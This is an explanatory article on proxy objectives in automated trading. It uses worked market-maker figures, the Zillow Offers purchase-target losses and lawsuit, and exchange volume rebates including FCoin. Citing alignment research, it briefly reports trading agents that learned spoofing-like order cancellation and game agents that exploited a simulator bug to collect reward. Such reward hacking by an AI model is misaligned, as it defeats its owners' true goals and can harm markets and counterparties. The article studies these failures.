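# Proxy objectives that diverge from firm profit in automated trading systems

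## Profit, proxies and how the two come apart

An automated trading system is a program that decides what to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, without a person approving each trade. Banks and specialist firms run these systems on stock and currency exchanges, and other companies use them to buy houses, bid for advertising space or set shop prices. The owner nearly always wants profit, but the engineers have to give the program something it can compute. They often pick a quantity that usually rises with profit and is easier to observe, such as the number of trades completed, the accuracy of a price forecast or the sales that follow an advertisement. That quantity is a proxy objective, or proxy, and profit is the true objective. If the actions that score best on the proxy differ from those that earn the most profit, the firm has misspecified its objective.

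### What profit includes

Profit here means what a firm keeps from its trades after all costs. The most obvious costs are fees to exchanges and brokers, followed by financing, which is the interest on borrowed money or the charge for borrowed shares. Another is price impact, which occurs when a firm's own orders move the price against it. A large purchase, for example, raises the price the firm pays for the last shares it buys. Inventory losses occur when assets the firm has bought fall in value before it sells them. Legal liability is also a cost, and often arises years after the trades.

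People writing an objective for a machine can easily forget legal liability. In *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Wei Jiang of Emory University imagines a program that times its owner's share buybacks so well that the pattern looks just like insider trading, although nobody designed it that way. She also mentions simulations in which trading agents learned to move prices in their favour by placing orders and quickly cancelling them. A human trader who did this with intent to deceive would be committing the crime of spoofing. Both programs would look successful to a firm that measured its profit before regulators intervened.

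A profit figure also needs a period and a level of risk. Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading*, give a common way to write both down for a dealer. The dealer maximizes

expected profit at date T − (γ/2) × the sum over time of σ²q²,

where q is the inventory held at each moment, σ is the volatility of the price and γ is the dealer's aversion to risk. Doubling the inventory quadruples the penalty. (Their own model drops the end date and discounts later profit instead.) Nobody can read γ off a set of accounts, so even the true objective contains a number that the firm has to choose.

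### Why firms use proxies all the same

Profit is often known only long after the decision that produced it. A house bought in March may sell in August, and a fine may follow a trade by years. Profit is also noisy, because a single day's result depends heavily on price movements the system did not cause. It is hard to attribute to one decision, since a loss on inventory can reflect the original purchase, the forecast behind it and a failure to sell sooner. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) find the same use of proxies across reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Designers choose a reward that is easier to measure or optimize than the true one, and in some applications they observe the true one only occasionally or never.

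### A market maker with a volume target

A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell an asset, and earns the difference between the two prices. The half-spread is the distance from either price to the middle price. With a middle price of $50.00 and a half-spread of 6 cents, the market maker buys at $49.94, sells at $50.06, and earns a gross 6 cents on each share traded.

Market makers also face adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to be accepted most often by those who know it is too generous. The market maker buys just before the price falls and sells just before it rises, which Barzykin and colleagues call the winner's curse. *High-frequency market-making with inventory constraints and directional bets* (2012) describes how market makers survive by recovering their losses to informed traders from the spread that everyone else pays. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026),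 in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, credit Glosten and Milgrom with showing that some spread would remain even without inventory or processing costs. They also cite an estimate by Aquilina and co-authors that, in large London stocks, races to trade against outdated quotes made up about a fifth of volume and cost about a third of the effective spread.

Suppose one share in ten goes to a trader who knows the price is about to move by 15 cents. Adverse selection then costs the market maker an average of 1.5 cents per share traded, and fees of half a cent bring the total to 2 cents. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) also derives an adverse-selection component of the spread that is linear in the informed fraction of traders. Suppose also that a narrower quote attracts more business, so at a half-spread of s cents the market maker trades (1,000 − 100s) thousand shares a day. Profit per share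 is s − 2 cents, and daily profit is that times the volume.

| Half-spread (cents) | Volume (thousand shares a day) | Net earning per share (cents) | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 6 | $12,000 |
| 6 | 400 | 4 | $16,000 |
| 4 | 600 | 2 | $12,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 0 | $0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −2 | −$20,000 |

As the market maker narrows its half-spread, volume and profit both rise until the half-spread reaches 6 cents. Below that, volume keeps rising but profit falls. Each 1-cent cut brings in 100,000 more shares but loses a cent on every share the market maker would have traded anyway. Cutting from 7 cents to 6 gains $4,000 on the added shares and loses $3,000 on the others, while cutting from 6 to 5 gains only $3,000 and loses $4,000.

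An analyst with records only from days with half-spreads of 9, 8, 7 and 6 cents could mistake volume for a safe target. Profit on those days was $7,000, $12,000, $15,000 and $16,000, and its correlation with volume was 0.96. A straight line fitted to the four points predicts a profit of $35,000 at a million shares a day, but the actual result is a loss of $20,000.

Checking the target against profit takes a long time. If price movements on inventory give the daily result a standard deviation of $80,000, the market maker needs about 100 days to distinguish a true average of $16,000 from zero at two standard errors. The average at 5 cents is only $1,000 lower than at 6 cents, so distinguishing those two would take about 51,000 trading days, or 200 years, at each setting. The two settings also differ in volume by 100,000 shares a day, but that difference would probably show within a week.

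The constant cost of 2 cents is a simplification. In the account that Adadurov and colleagues take from Copeland and Galai, informed traders stay away when their advantage is smaller than the half-spread, so a narrower quote lets in some whom a wider one would keep out. Barzykin and colleagues point out that a trade at a quote far from the market is rare but may reveal more when it happens, which can have the opposite effect. Either effect would move the turning point without removing it, because a half-spread below the cost per share loses money at any volume.

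A measure of trade quality does not solve the problem by itself either. *Optimal Adaptive Market Making* (2026) divides the cost of adverse selection by the half-spread and calls a trade profitable, before inventory and hedging costs, when the ratio is below 1. With fees included, the ratio here is one third at a half-spread of 6 cents and exactly 1 at 2 cents. The ratio is a useful check, but minimizing it alone would fail at the opposite end from maximizing volume, because it is lowest at a half-spread of just under 10 cents, where almost nobody trades.

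### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a regularity found in past data is likely to collapse when policymakers try to use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader claim that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how likely the gap is to take extreme values. The market maker is in the strong form below 6 cents.

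Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the mechanisms into four.

The regressional variant requires only noise. A firm tests a thousand trading strategies on old data and keeps the one with the highest profit. That strategy is probably good, but it was probably also lucky. If skill and luck vary equally across the strategies and both follow a normal distribution, a strategy that beat the average by $2 million in the test should beat it by about $1 million afterwards. Every inexact measure has this problem, but the harm is mild because the strategy with the best test result still has the highest expected profit. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this hardly resembles what the original law was about. The objection seems fair, because the firm earns less than the test suggested but the statistical relationship between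 test profit and later profit has not collapsed.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization takes the system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relation between measure and goal, as happened to the analyst with the four data points. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where someone fitted too simple a relation, like the straight line above, from cases where the relation itself changes at some boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the step from the regressional to the extremal variant to the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and stresses that the behaviour can change with little or no warning.

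In the causal variant, the proxy and profit share a cause, and the firm raises the proxy without affecting that cause. A market maker's volume and profit both go up on days when many ordinary investors trade. If the firm instead raises volume by buying from one dealer and selling to another at the same price, ordinary investors trade no more than before, and the firm loses two sets of fees.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. Suppose a market maker notices that small orders usually come from uninformed customers and starts offering better prices on small orders. Informed traders then split their large orders into small ones, so order size stops being informative because the market maker acted on it. Manheim and Garrabrant also class the "cobra effect" as adversarial. In this case, the party that sets the measure pays others to raise it, and they find an easier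 way to do so than the one intended.

### Three ways to misspecify an objective

Goodhart's law describes what happens under optimization, while Pan and colleagues classify errors in the objective itself. Their example is traffic control, where the true aim is short commutes with little acceleration.

Misweighting means that the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions, as when the traffic objective penalizes acceleration too lightly. If a dealer sets γ too low, the formula still includes both profit and inventory risk, but the dealer holds too much inventory. In an ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. The traffic designer substitutes average speed for commute time, and the market maker substitutes volume for profit. In an error of scope, the proxy covers too small an area or too short a period. A city that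 monitors only its highways may push congestion into side streets. A firm that judges each trading desk on its own profit at the end of the day misses the losses that the desk carries into the next week and any price impact it has on other desks.

Such errors do not always hurt. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards, and five led to poor results on the true reward. They also found that reward hacking, which is scoring well on the proxy in ways that fail the true objective, occurred even when the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation. The 0.96 above therefore does not rule out reward hacking.

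Many firms keep profit in the objective and add a bonus for volume. In the market-maker example this compromise is fairly harmless. A bonus of 1 cent a share moves the best-scoring half-spread from 6 cents to 5.5 and costs the firm $250 a day, and the bonus would have to reach 8 cents before profit fell to zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a setting in which a similar mistake does far more harm. A system can reach a goal worth a large reward by passing through an intermediate state that is worth nothing in itself, but the designer mistakenly gives that state a twentieth of the goal's reward. Reaching the goal sends the system back to a long wait without reward, so the best-scoring policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) is to stay at the intermediate state permanently. The harm is smaller for a market maker because it earns volume and profit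 at the same instant. A firm that buys slow-selling assets is closer to the second case, because it can collect credit for purchases every day but learns about profit much later.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that merely omits some of what the owner values. They describe the world by L attributes, and the owner's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a cost function that also rises with every attribute must not exceed zero, and each attribute has a lower bound. The owner can name only some of the attributes, and a machine then improves the world step by step according to those alone.

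Their first theorem is that if this process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its bound. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which the machine could use to increase an attribute the proxy does count, so the process would not yet have settled.

In one example of the model, a content recommendation service has four equally weighted goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, the machine ends with about 7 of each and none of the other two, for a total near 14.

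The second theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a compactness condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness means roughly that, for any given level of utility, a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or takes utility below that level. It holds if each attribute has diminishing value and rising cost, and some technical assumptions are met.

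The market maker's proxy includes volume but omits the half-spread, so optimizing it pushes the half-spread to the lowest value the software allows. If that value is zero, the firm loses $20,000 a day. If the software accepts negative values, the firm can buy above the middle price and sell below it. At a half-spread of −2 cents, it trades 1.2 million shares and loses $48,000.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth first objects to this dependence on the floor. The theorem shows that optimization would be ruinous if the lower bounds were low enough, but in a given case they may not be. In his example, true utility is the sum of two goods, x and y, each with a floor of zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x alone gives a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each good and a slight gain for someone who started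 with 2 of each. In this respect, compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail.

He also finds it too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail where such a limit exists. Shareholders with limited liability can lose no more than their investment, so on a strict reading the second theorem does not apply to them.

Neth proposes other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in the best attainable state, so maximizing the proxy misses that state. The stricter Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave the owner worse off than doing nothing. A market maker that quotes 6 cents and has a floor of zero meets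 this stricter condition, but one that quotes 9 cents and has a hard floor of 4 cents does not, and a volume target would raise its profit from $7,000 to $12,000.

The results describe the end state of optimization and, without further assumptions, do not show how soon the damage begins. The model also treats the proxy as a subset of the things the owner values, whereas a firm values trading volume only because it tends to accompany profit. Neth shows that the first theorem still holds in this case, because its proof requires only that the proxy rise with the features it counts.

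### Four causes of the same loss

Suppose a market maker loses $20,000 in a day. One possible cause is a wrong objective. The engineers may have set the system to maximize volume, so it quoted a half-spread of zero and traded a million shares. It then scored well on volume while losing money, and a high proxy with low profit is the usual sign of a wrong objective.

A wrong forecast can produce the same loss. Suppose the system optimizes for profit, forecasts the usual cost of 2 cents a share and quotes 6 cents. News then breaks, informed traders arrive and the actual cost is 11 cents. The market maker loses 5 cents on each of 400,000 shares.

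The system may instead be incapable, meaning that its objective is right and its estimates are sound but it cannot act on them, perhaps because it updates its quotes too slowly. Adadurov and colleagues calculated that, in four cryptocurrency trading pools, repricing every second instead of every twelve seconds would remove 84.5% of the expected price shock to a standing quote.

The last possibility is a software fault. The system correctly computes a half-spread of 6 cents, but another piece of code reads a blank field and sends zero to the exchange. The firm trades a million shares and loses $20,000. The exchange's records show the same quotes, volume and loss as on the day with the volume target. Only the firm's internal logs show the difference, because they record the half-spread the system computed before the order went out.

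Bad forecasts, slow systems and wrong objectives need different remedies. A firm can improve a bad forecast with better data and a slow system with faster machines. If the objective is wrong, faster machines only bring the system to the zero half-spread sooner. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract that cannot cover every contingency, and repeats a 2016 list by Amodei and co-authors of ways AI systems cause accidents. The list leaves out ordinary programming errors. It includes side effects and reward hacking, which are failures of the objective, and differences between training and deployment, which often appear as bad forecasts.

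More than one cause can operate at once. In one experiment by Pan and colleagues, a video game rewarded planes for staying in the air and rarely firing. Some agents found a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, and collected the reward there. The fault was in the software, but that particular objective made it worth exploiting. Outside a simulator, causes are also harder to identify because, as Neth points out, the harm from a proxy may appear late and value may be falling for unrelated reasons, such as a hostile competitor or a natural disaster. When a firm loses money on houses in a turning market, as Zillow did in 2021, its accounts alone are not enough to determine which of the four causes was at work.

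## Zillow Offers: a target for the number of homes bought

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. From April 2018 until November 2021 it also ran Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, repaired them and resold them. Zillow's executives set a target for how many homes it would buy. When purchases fell behind the target in early 2021, Zillow raised its offers. It bought five times as many homes in the third quarter as in the first, and then closed the business with losses of several hundred million dollars.

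The evidence about what happened inside the company is uneven. Zillow published its results and its reasons for closing Zillow Offers. The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider later interviewed current and former employees, most of them unnamed. Shareholders who sued Zillow drew on those articles and the accounts of five former employees for their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which gives only their side of the case. Zillow denied fraud and agreed to settle in October 2026, so no trial has tested the shareholders' account.

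### How Zillow bought and sold a house

Companies of this kind call themselves instant buyers, or iBuyers. Zillow's process began with the Zestimate, the computer estimate of current value that Zillow publishes for more than 100 million American homes. When an owner asked for an offer, pricing staff adjusted that estimate. Other models then forecast how long the house would take to sell and how much its value would change in the meantime. Zillow used the resulting expected resale price as its initial offer.

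An inspector then visited and listed the repairs the house needed. Zillow deducted their cost and made a final offer, and the owner could choose a closing date 7 to 90 days away. After the purchase, Zillow made the repairs and put the house on the market. From February 2021, it used the Zestimate on its website as the initial cash offer for some homes.

Zillow charged the seller a fee, similar to an estate agent's commission, and planned to make its money from that fee rather than from a rise in the home's price. Rich Barton, its co-founder and chief executive, told investors in February 2021, "We're not targeting making money on the transaction itself." The expected margin was therefore thin, so Zillow would lose money if it offered slightly too much, and the owner would sell elsewhere if it offered slightly too little.

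### Why the executives wanted scale

When Barton returned as chief executive in February 2019, he announced goals of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month and, within five years, bringing in $20 billion a year from that business. The whole company's revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion. Revenue growth in its older business, selling advertising to estate agents, had fallen from 98% in 2015 to 24% in 2018.

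Barton gave several reasons for hurrying. A larger business could negotiate lower costs and spread them over more homes. He also thought the market might end up as "winner take most", and Zillow had started behind Opendoor, which had been buying homes since 2014. Each house was also a chance to sell a mortgage or closing services, and Zillow could refer owners who declined its offer to agents who advertised with it.

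Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, described a "guardrail" to reassure investors that growth would not mean reckless buying. Zillow would keep its return per home, before interest, between a 2% loss and a 2% gain. On $20 billion of sales, that range runs from a $400 million loss to a $400 million gain.

Zillow had some reason to pursue scale. It reported a return of 5.49% per home in the first quarter of 2021, yet its Homes segment lost about $118 million before tax over the first half of that year, according to figures published with its third-quarter results (Zillow, 2021). A few thousand houses could not cover the segment's overheads. As long as each house earned something, buying more would help, so the number of purchases was a reasonable proxy for progress towards profit. However, the guardrail also allowed negative returns, and each extra house bought at a negative return reduced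 the segment's total profit.

### From the missed target to the closure

In the first quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 1,856 homes and sold 1,965, so its inventory shrank. Parker told investors in May that purchases were "not quite at the pace we planned". The 5.49% return was well above the guardrail, and Zillow attributed much of it to the strong housing market. Its offers had not kept up with rising prices, so the owners who accepted sold cheaply and many others presumably refused.

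Profit per home was good that quarter. But according to a Wall Street Journal article that the shareholders quote at length, Joshua Swift, a senior vice president, told a meeting that the shortfall in homes bought was "code red". A former data scientist at Zillow told the shareholders he had learned that the company thought it was underestimating the rise in prices, making too much money on each sale and gaining too little market share. His team ran a dashboard called Goals Pacing, updated daily, that tracked requests, offers, acceptances and purchases against the plan.

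Zillow responded with Project Ketchup, whose name was a pun on "catch up". Former employees date its start between February and June 2021, perhaps because it reached different teams at different times. The Journal reported that Zillow built automatic add-ons into its pricing system to raise offers above the value its algorithm and analysts had chosen. One, the "gross pricing overlay", could add as much as 7%. Bloomberg reported that increases called "offer calibration" added tens of thousands of dollars to offers on some homes.

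Zillow also deducted less for repairs from its offers. Business Insider reported that the company shortened the list of jobs for many houses and cut the rates it would pay for some kinds of work, which raised the final offer without changing the estimate of the home's value. Contractors then had more houses to repair for less money on each, and some put Zillow's jobs last or stopped taking them. The shareholders allege that a substantial backlog had built up by July. Business Insider put the cost of holding each unsold house at about $225 a day.

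The Journal reported that some employees complained about prices in meetings and on the company's internal chat, and that managers left most of the complaints unaddressed or replied that the model was working as intended. A renovations manager told the shareholders' lawyers that it was common knowledge among staff that the offers exceeded what the homes were worth.

Purchases rose to a record 3,805 in the second quarter. In August Zillow credited the increase to strong demand and better pricing models, including a new version of the Zestimate. The shareholders allege that this was misleading because the add-ons had produced the increase. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes, or about 3,200 a month, nearly two thirds of the goal set for 2024. It sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

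Zillow Offers ended quickly. On 4 October, analysts at RBC Capital Markets warned, based on listings around Phoenix, that Zillow had overpaid for many of its homes. Two weeks later, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing its repair backlog. On 1 November, news outlets reported an analysis in which KeyBanc Capital Markets found that most of Zillow's homes were worth less than the company had paid for them. Around then, Zillow held about 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract, according to RISMedia's *Zillow flames out ibuying cites unpredictability* (2021).

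Zillow announced the closure on 2 November. It wrote down its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to take possession of. The Homes segment lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Barton and Parker said in a letter to shareholders, which WRAL TechWire quoted, that the company would cut about 25% of its workforce. It employed more than 6,400 people, so this meant cutting at least 1,600 jobs.

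### How an add-on turns purchases into losses

To see how such an add-on works, suppose 1,000 owners ask an instant buyer for an offer, and its models value each house at $400,000 after repairs. The buyer offers that amount and expects its fee to exceed its costs by 2% of the price, or $8,000 a house. At this price 300 owners accept, and each $4,000 added to the offer would persuade another 60.

To get more houses, the buyer adds 5%, or $20,000, to every offer, and the number of owners who accept rises from 300 to 600. The increase turns an expected gain of $8,000 a house into an expected loss of $12,000, and the buyer pays it even to the 300 owners who would have accepted the original offer.

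That assumes the estimates are exact. Suppose instead that half the houses are worth $8,000 more than the estimate and half $8,000 less, and that the owners know which kind they have. Owners of the overvalued houses accept more often, which is the adverse selection that market makers face. The buyer gets 90 undervalued and 210 overvalued houses without the add-on, and 240 and 360 with it.

| | No add-on | 5% add-on |
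|---|---|---|
| Houses bought | 300 | 600 |
| Average result per house, exact estimates | $8,000 | −$12,000 |
| Total, exact estimates | $2.4 million | −$7.2 million |
| Average result per house, estimates off by $8,000 | $4,800 | −$13,600 |
| Total, estimates off by $8,000 | $1.44 million | −$8.16 million |

Adverse selection costs the buyer $960,000 at either price. It makes a bad month worse, but the add-on does most of the damage.

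Buying more houses does not make the buyer profitable. Overheads of $3.6 million would come to $12,000 a house on 300 houses and $6,000 a house on 600. A manager tracking overheads per house would see them halve, while the firm's total loss, with the inexact estimates, grew from about $2.2 million to $11.8 million.

A rising market can hide all of this for a while. If each house gains $16,000 more than the models forecast before the buyer resells it, the average result with the add-on goes from a loss of $13,600 to a gain of $2,400. Over 600 houses the buyer makes $1.44 million, exactly what it had expected to make without the add-on. Those accounts would not show that it had overpaid until prices stopped rising more than the models forecast.

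### Why the guardrail did not stop the buying

Zillow's managers received a count of purchases every day, but the company measured its return on homes after selling them, months after it had set the purchase prices. Its published counts imply that it entered the third quarter with a little over 3,100 homes, so all 3,032 homes it sold that quarter could have been bought before July. In that case, managers would have learned little from the returns on those sales about the 9,680 homes Zillow bought during the quarter.

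The range was also wide. Subtracting the largest reported add-on, 7%, from the first quarter's return of 5.49% leaves a loss of about 1.5%, which is still inside the guardrail. This estimate is rough because the two percentages are of slightly different amounts. But it suggests that Zillow could have applied that add-on to every house and kept its promise to investors if prices had kept rising as they had in the months before, so the promise depended on a forecast of prices, as the offers did.

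### Forecasts, managers, sellers and repairs

Zillow blamed its forecasts. Barton said the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The unexpectedly high returns in early 2021 show that the models did fail to keep up with the market then. It is harder to establish that the forecasts were too high in the summer, because the price Zillow paid for a house included both a forecast and any add-on applied to it. A resale value below that price is therefore not enough to prove that the forecast was wrong.

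Stan Humphries, Zillow's chief analytics officer, had said in February 2021 that when owners turned down an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. This is limited evidence that Zillow's estimates were good, because it covers only houses Zillow didn't buy. The houses it did buy came from owners who found its offers good enough to accept. If the offers were about right for the owners who refused, they were probably somewhat generous to those who accepted.

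Business Insider's sources said the pricing system worked reasonably well until overexuberant managers overrode it. The timing fits, since purchases doubled after the add-ons began and then more than doubled again. But the system was not working well in the spring, when its offers were too low and some increase was the right correction.

It matters more how Zillow decided the size of the increase and when to stop. A firm correcting a forecast would raise its offers by the amount of the error and lower them as the error shrank, while a firm pursuing a number of purchases would keep raising them until it reached that number. The former data scientist said that Zillow raised its offers several times between May and July, when purchases were already far above their first-quarter pace. The shareholders allege that it did so without regard to where the market was going. If that is right, the add-ons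 began as a correction to the forecast and became a way to meet the target.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the add-ons can explain. The $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes bought in the quarter, or 8% of Zillow's average sale price of $387,000 in those months. The return per home had been about 5.5% at the start of the year, so the change is between 13 and 14 percentage points, though the comparison is loose because these are different accounting measures. A single add-on of at most 7% accounts for only about half the change, and for less if Zillow did not always apply it in full. The rest has to come from other add-ons, the smaller repair deductions, adverse selection or a market that did worse than the models predicted.

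Any instant offer carries some adverse selection, because the owner has lived in the house and the buyer has at most inspected it. This may help to explain why Zillow Offers made no money in its early years, but it does not easily explain a sudden change within six months, because it was there all along. In the example above, adverse selection costs the buyer the same total with or without the add-on. Real sellers may behave differently, but for adverse selection to be the main cause, the houses on offer in the summer would have had to be much worse, relative to their estimates, than those in the spring.

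Limited repair capacity hurt sales. Zillow said it was the main reason the segment's revenue was $1.2 billion instead of the expected $1.45 billion or so. But it explains little of the write-down. At $225 a day, a house would have to sit for about 140 days to cost $31,000, and even a house bought on the first day of the quarter had been held for only 92 days by the end. Delay also left Zillow holding more homes if prices weakened, though the cost of that depended on the market. If the press accounts are right, Zillow helped cause the shortage of contractors by cutting their rates while sending them more houses.

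None of these accounts includes a software fault. The add-ons apparently did what their programmers intended.

Most likely, a forecasting problem and a purchase target made each other worse. Even if another explanation is right, the target mattered because it determined how many houses the error applied to. If Zillow had bought at its first-quarter pace and lost the same $31,000 on each house, the write-down would have been about $58 million instead of $304 million. Zillow's own reasoning when it closed the business also suggests that volume mattered. It had always said that the business would be consistently profitable only at scale, and ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes its conclusion that reaching that scale would need too much capital and make its earnings too volatile.

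### Opendoor and Offerpad

Zillow was the third large company in this market, after Opendoor and Offerpad, which started in 2014 and 2015. Wedbush, an investment firm, estimated that Opendoor had about three quarters of the market in 2017. Zillow's share had reached roughly 25% by the end of 2020, and Project Ketchup was supposed to help it catch Opendoor.

Opendoor had no equivalent of Project Ketchup, but its investors made a similar accusation, which counts against a purely internal explanation of Zillow's trouble. They claimed that Opendoor had misrepresented the predictive power of its pricing system, and the company paid $39 million to settle, according to RISMedia's *Opendoor pays 39 million to settle claims it misrepresented predictive powers* (2025). The settlement treats people who bought shares between late 2020 and early 2022 as having lost the most, a period that includes both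 Zillow's buying surge of 2021 and the closure of Zillow Offers. Whistleblowers in the case alleged that Opendoor "did not do any research" on markets it planned to enter. They said that in San Francisco the company did not know it had to attach disclosure documents to its listings to receive offers until an employee pointed this out.

The whistleblowers complained more about weak forecasts and poor local knowledge than about deliberate overpayment. Their complaints suggest that automated pricing of houses was difficult for anyone in those years, and that Zillow added a purchase target to an already difficult forecasting problem. However, a settlement is weak evidence about causes. A proper test would compare what each company earned on similar houses bought in the same city and month.

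### The shareholders' lawsuit

Zillow's share price fell 32% over two days in November 2021, and the first shareholders sued within two weeks. The case began as Barua v. Zillow Group and is also known by the name of its lead plaintiff, Jeremy Jaeger. It covers people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. The plaintiffs claim that executives misled them about why purchases were rising, how accurate the pricing was and how long the savings on repairs would last. The court never had to decide which of the explanations above was correct, because overpaying for houses is not securities fraud.

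The judge refused, at least in part, to dismiss the shareholders' lawsuit, and in August 2024 he allowed them to sue as a class (Law360, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*). He then paused the case while Zillow appealed, according to Hagens Berman (2024), the law firm that represents the shareholders. Zillow argued that the disputed statements had not affected its share price, but a federal appeals court upheld the class in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping*, 2025). The judge set a trial for September 2027.

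That trial is now unlikely. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's challenge in October 2026, and about three weeks later the company agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the case (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). Zillow admitted no wrongdoing and expects insurance to cover about $48 million (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action over failed real estate venture*). It recorded the remaining $165 million as a cost in its third-quarter results, where it accounts for more than all of the quarter's $158 million loss (Zillow, 2026). This cost is more than half the original write-down and came five years after the purchases.

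The judge still has to approve the settlement. When it announced the deal, Hagens Berman (2026) said the shareholders' lawyers would first ask for preliminary approval. Class members can then object or withdraw before the judge makes a final decision.

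## Exchanges that pay for trading volume

An exchange that wants more trades usually pays other people to make them, whereas Zillow's managers raised the company's own offers to meet a purchase target. The exchange publishes a rule, such as a set number of tokens per dollar traded, and outside firms write programs to earn as much as they can under it. The exchange's own software may not optimize anything. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The outcome depends largely on whether a pointless trade costs the trader more than the exchange pays for it.

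### Why exchanges want volume and how they buy it

An exchange charges fees on trades, so more volume usually means more revenue. Volume also attracts traders, who prefer a liquid market because they can trade quickly without moving the price much. Each trader who joins makes the market more liquid for the next. A new exchange struggles to attract its first traders because its market isn't liquid yet.

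On many stock exchanges, the trader who accepts a posted offer (the taker) pays a fee, and the exchange passes part of it as a rebate to the trader who posted the offer (the maker). Suppose the taker pays 0.30 cents a share and the maker receives 0.20. A market maker with costs of 2 cents a share then breaks even at a half-spread of 1.8 cents, so it can quote customers better prices. Customers gain less than the narrower spread suggests, because they pay for some of it through the taker fee. The market maker collects the rebate only when someone accepts its quote, and a firm that traded with itself would lose 0.10 cents a share.

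Volume tiers weaken that protection. They give a member a larger rebate or a lower fee once its volume passes a threshold. Suppose a firm has earned rebates on 10 million shares this month, and at 11 million the rebate on all of them rises by 0.05 cents per share. Trading a million shares with itself would cost the firm at most $1,000 and bring in $5,000. The law forbids such self-trading on stock exchanges, but a broker close to a threshold can send its customers' orders to the exchange that pays it, even if another would serve them better.

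In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed the *Transaction Fee Pilot for NMS Stocks* to measure how fees and rebates affect order routing and market quality. In 2023, in *Volume-Based Exchange Transaction Pricing for NMS Stocks*, it proposed banning volume-based pricing on orders that brokers handle for customers in certain stocks. According to Global Trading's *SEC takes hatchet to payment for order flow, best execution proposals*, the SEC argued that volume tiers "raise competitive concerns" and can worsen conflicts of interest in routing. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body with an interest in the outcome, replied that the ban would raise trading costs and hurt retail traders. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

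### FCoin and transaction-fee mining

FCoin, a Chinese cryptocurrency exchange, opened in late May 2018 with a much more generous rule. It refunded users' transaction fees the next day in its own token, FT, and set aside 51% of 10 billion FT for these refunds (FCoin, *Trans-Fee Mining Model*, 2018). Cryptonewz (2018) reported that FCoin also promised to pay out 80% of each day's fees to people who held FT all day.

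A full refund in cash would leave a trader no better off for trading with itself, but a refund in tokens can be worth more than the fee. Suppose a bot trades $1 million of bitcoin with itself and pays 0.1% on each side, or $2,000 in total. The exchange credits it with $2,000 of tokens, which rise 20% before the bot sells them for $2,400. The bot has made $400 without taking any risk on bitcoin. The exchange has collected $2,000 for tokens it could have sold for $2,400, so it gives away $400 each time. The bot can repeat the trade as fast as the exchange's computers allow, so volume keeps growing as long as the tokens are worth more than the fees.

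FT rose a hundredfold in a week or two, according to FCoin's founder, Zhang Jian. Over two weeks that is an average of 39% a day, nearly twice the rise in the example. The daily payments probably helped, because more trading meant more fees for FT holders and so a better reason to buy FT. The process reverses when the price falls. Bots stop trading once the tokens they receive are worth less than the fees, and holders then lose the income that made FT attractive.

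Within a month, Chinese media were asking whether bots were sending fake trades to collect FT. Zhang said every trade was authentic, though in its own publicity that August, FCoin acknowledged that some holders traded frequently to get more tokens. Changpeng Zhao, then head of rival exchange Binance, called the scheme another way of selling new tokens to the public, since customers paid in bitcoin and ether and got FT back.

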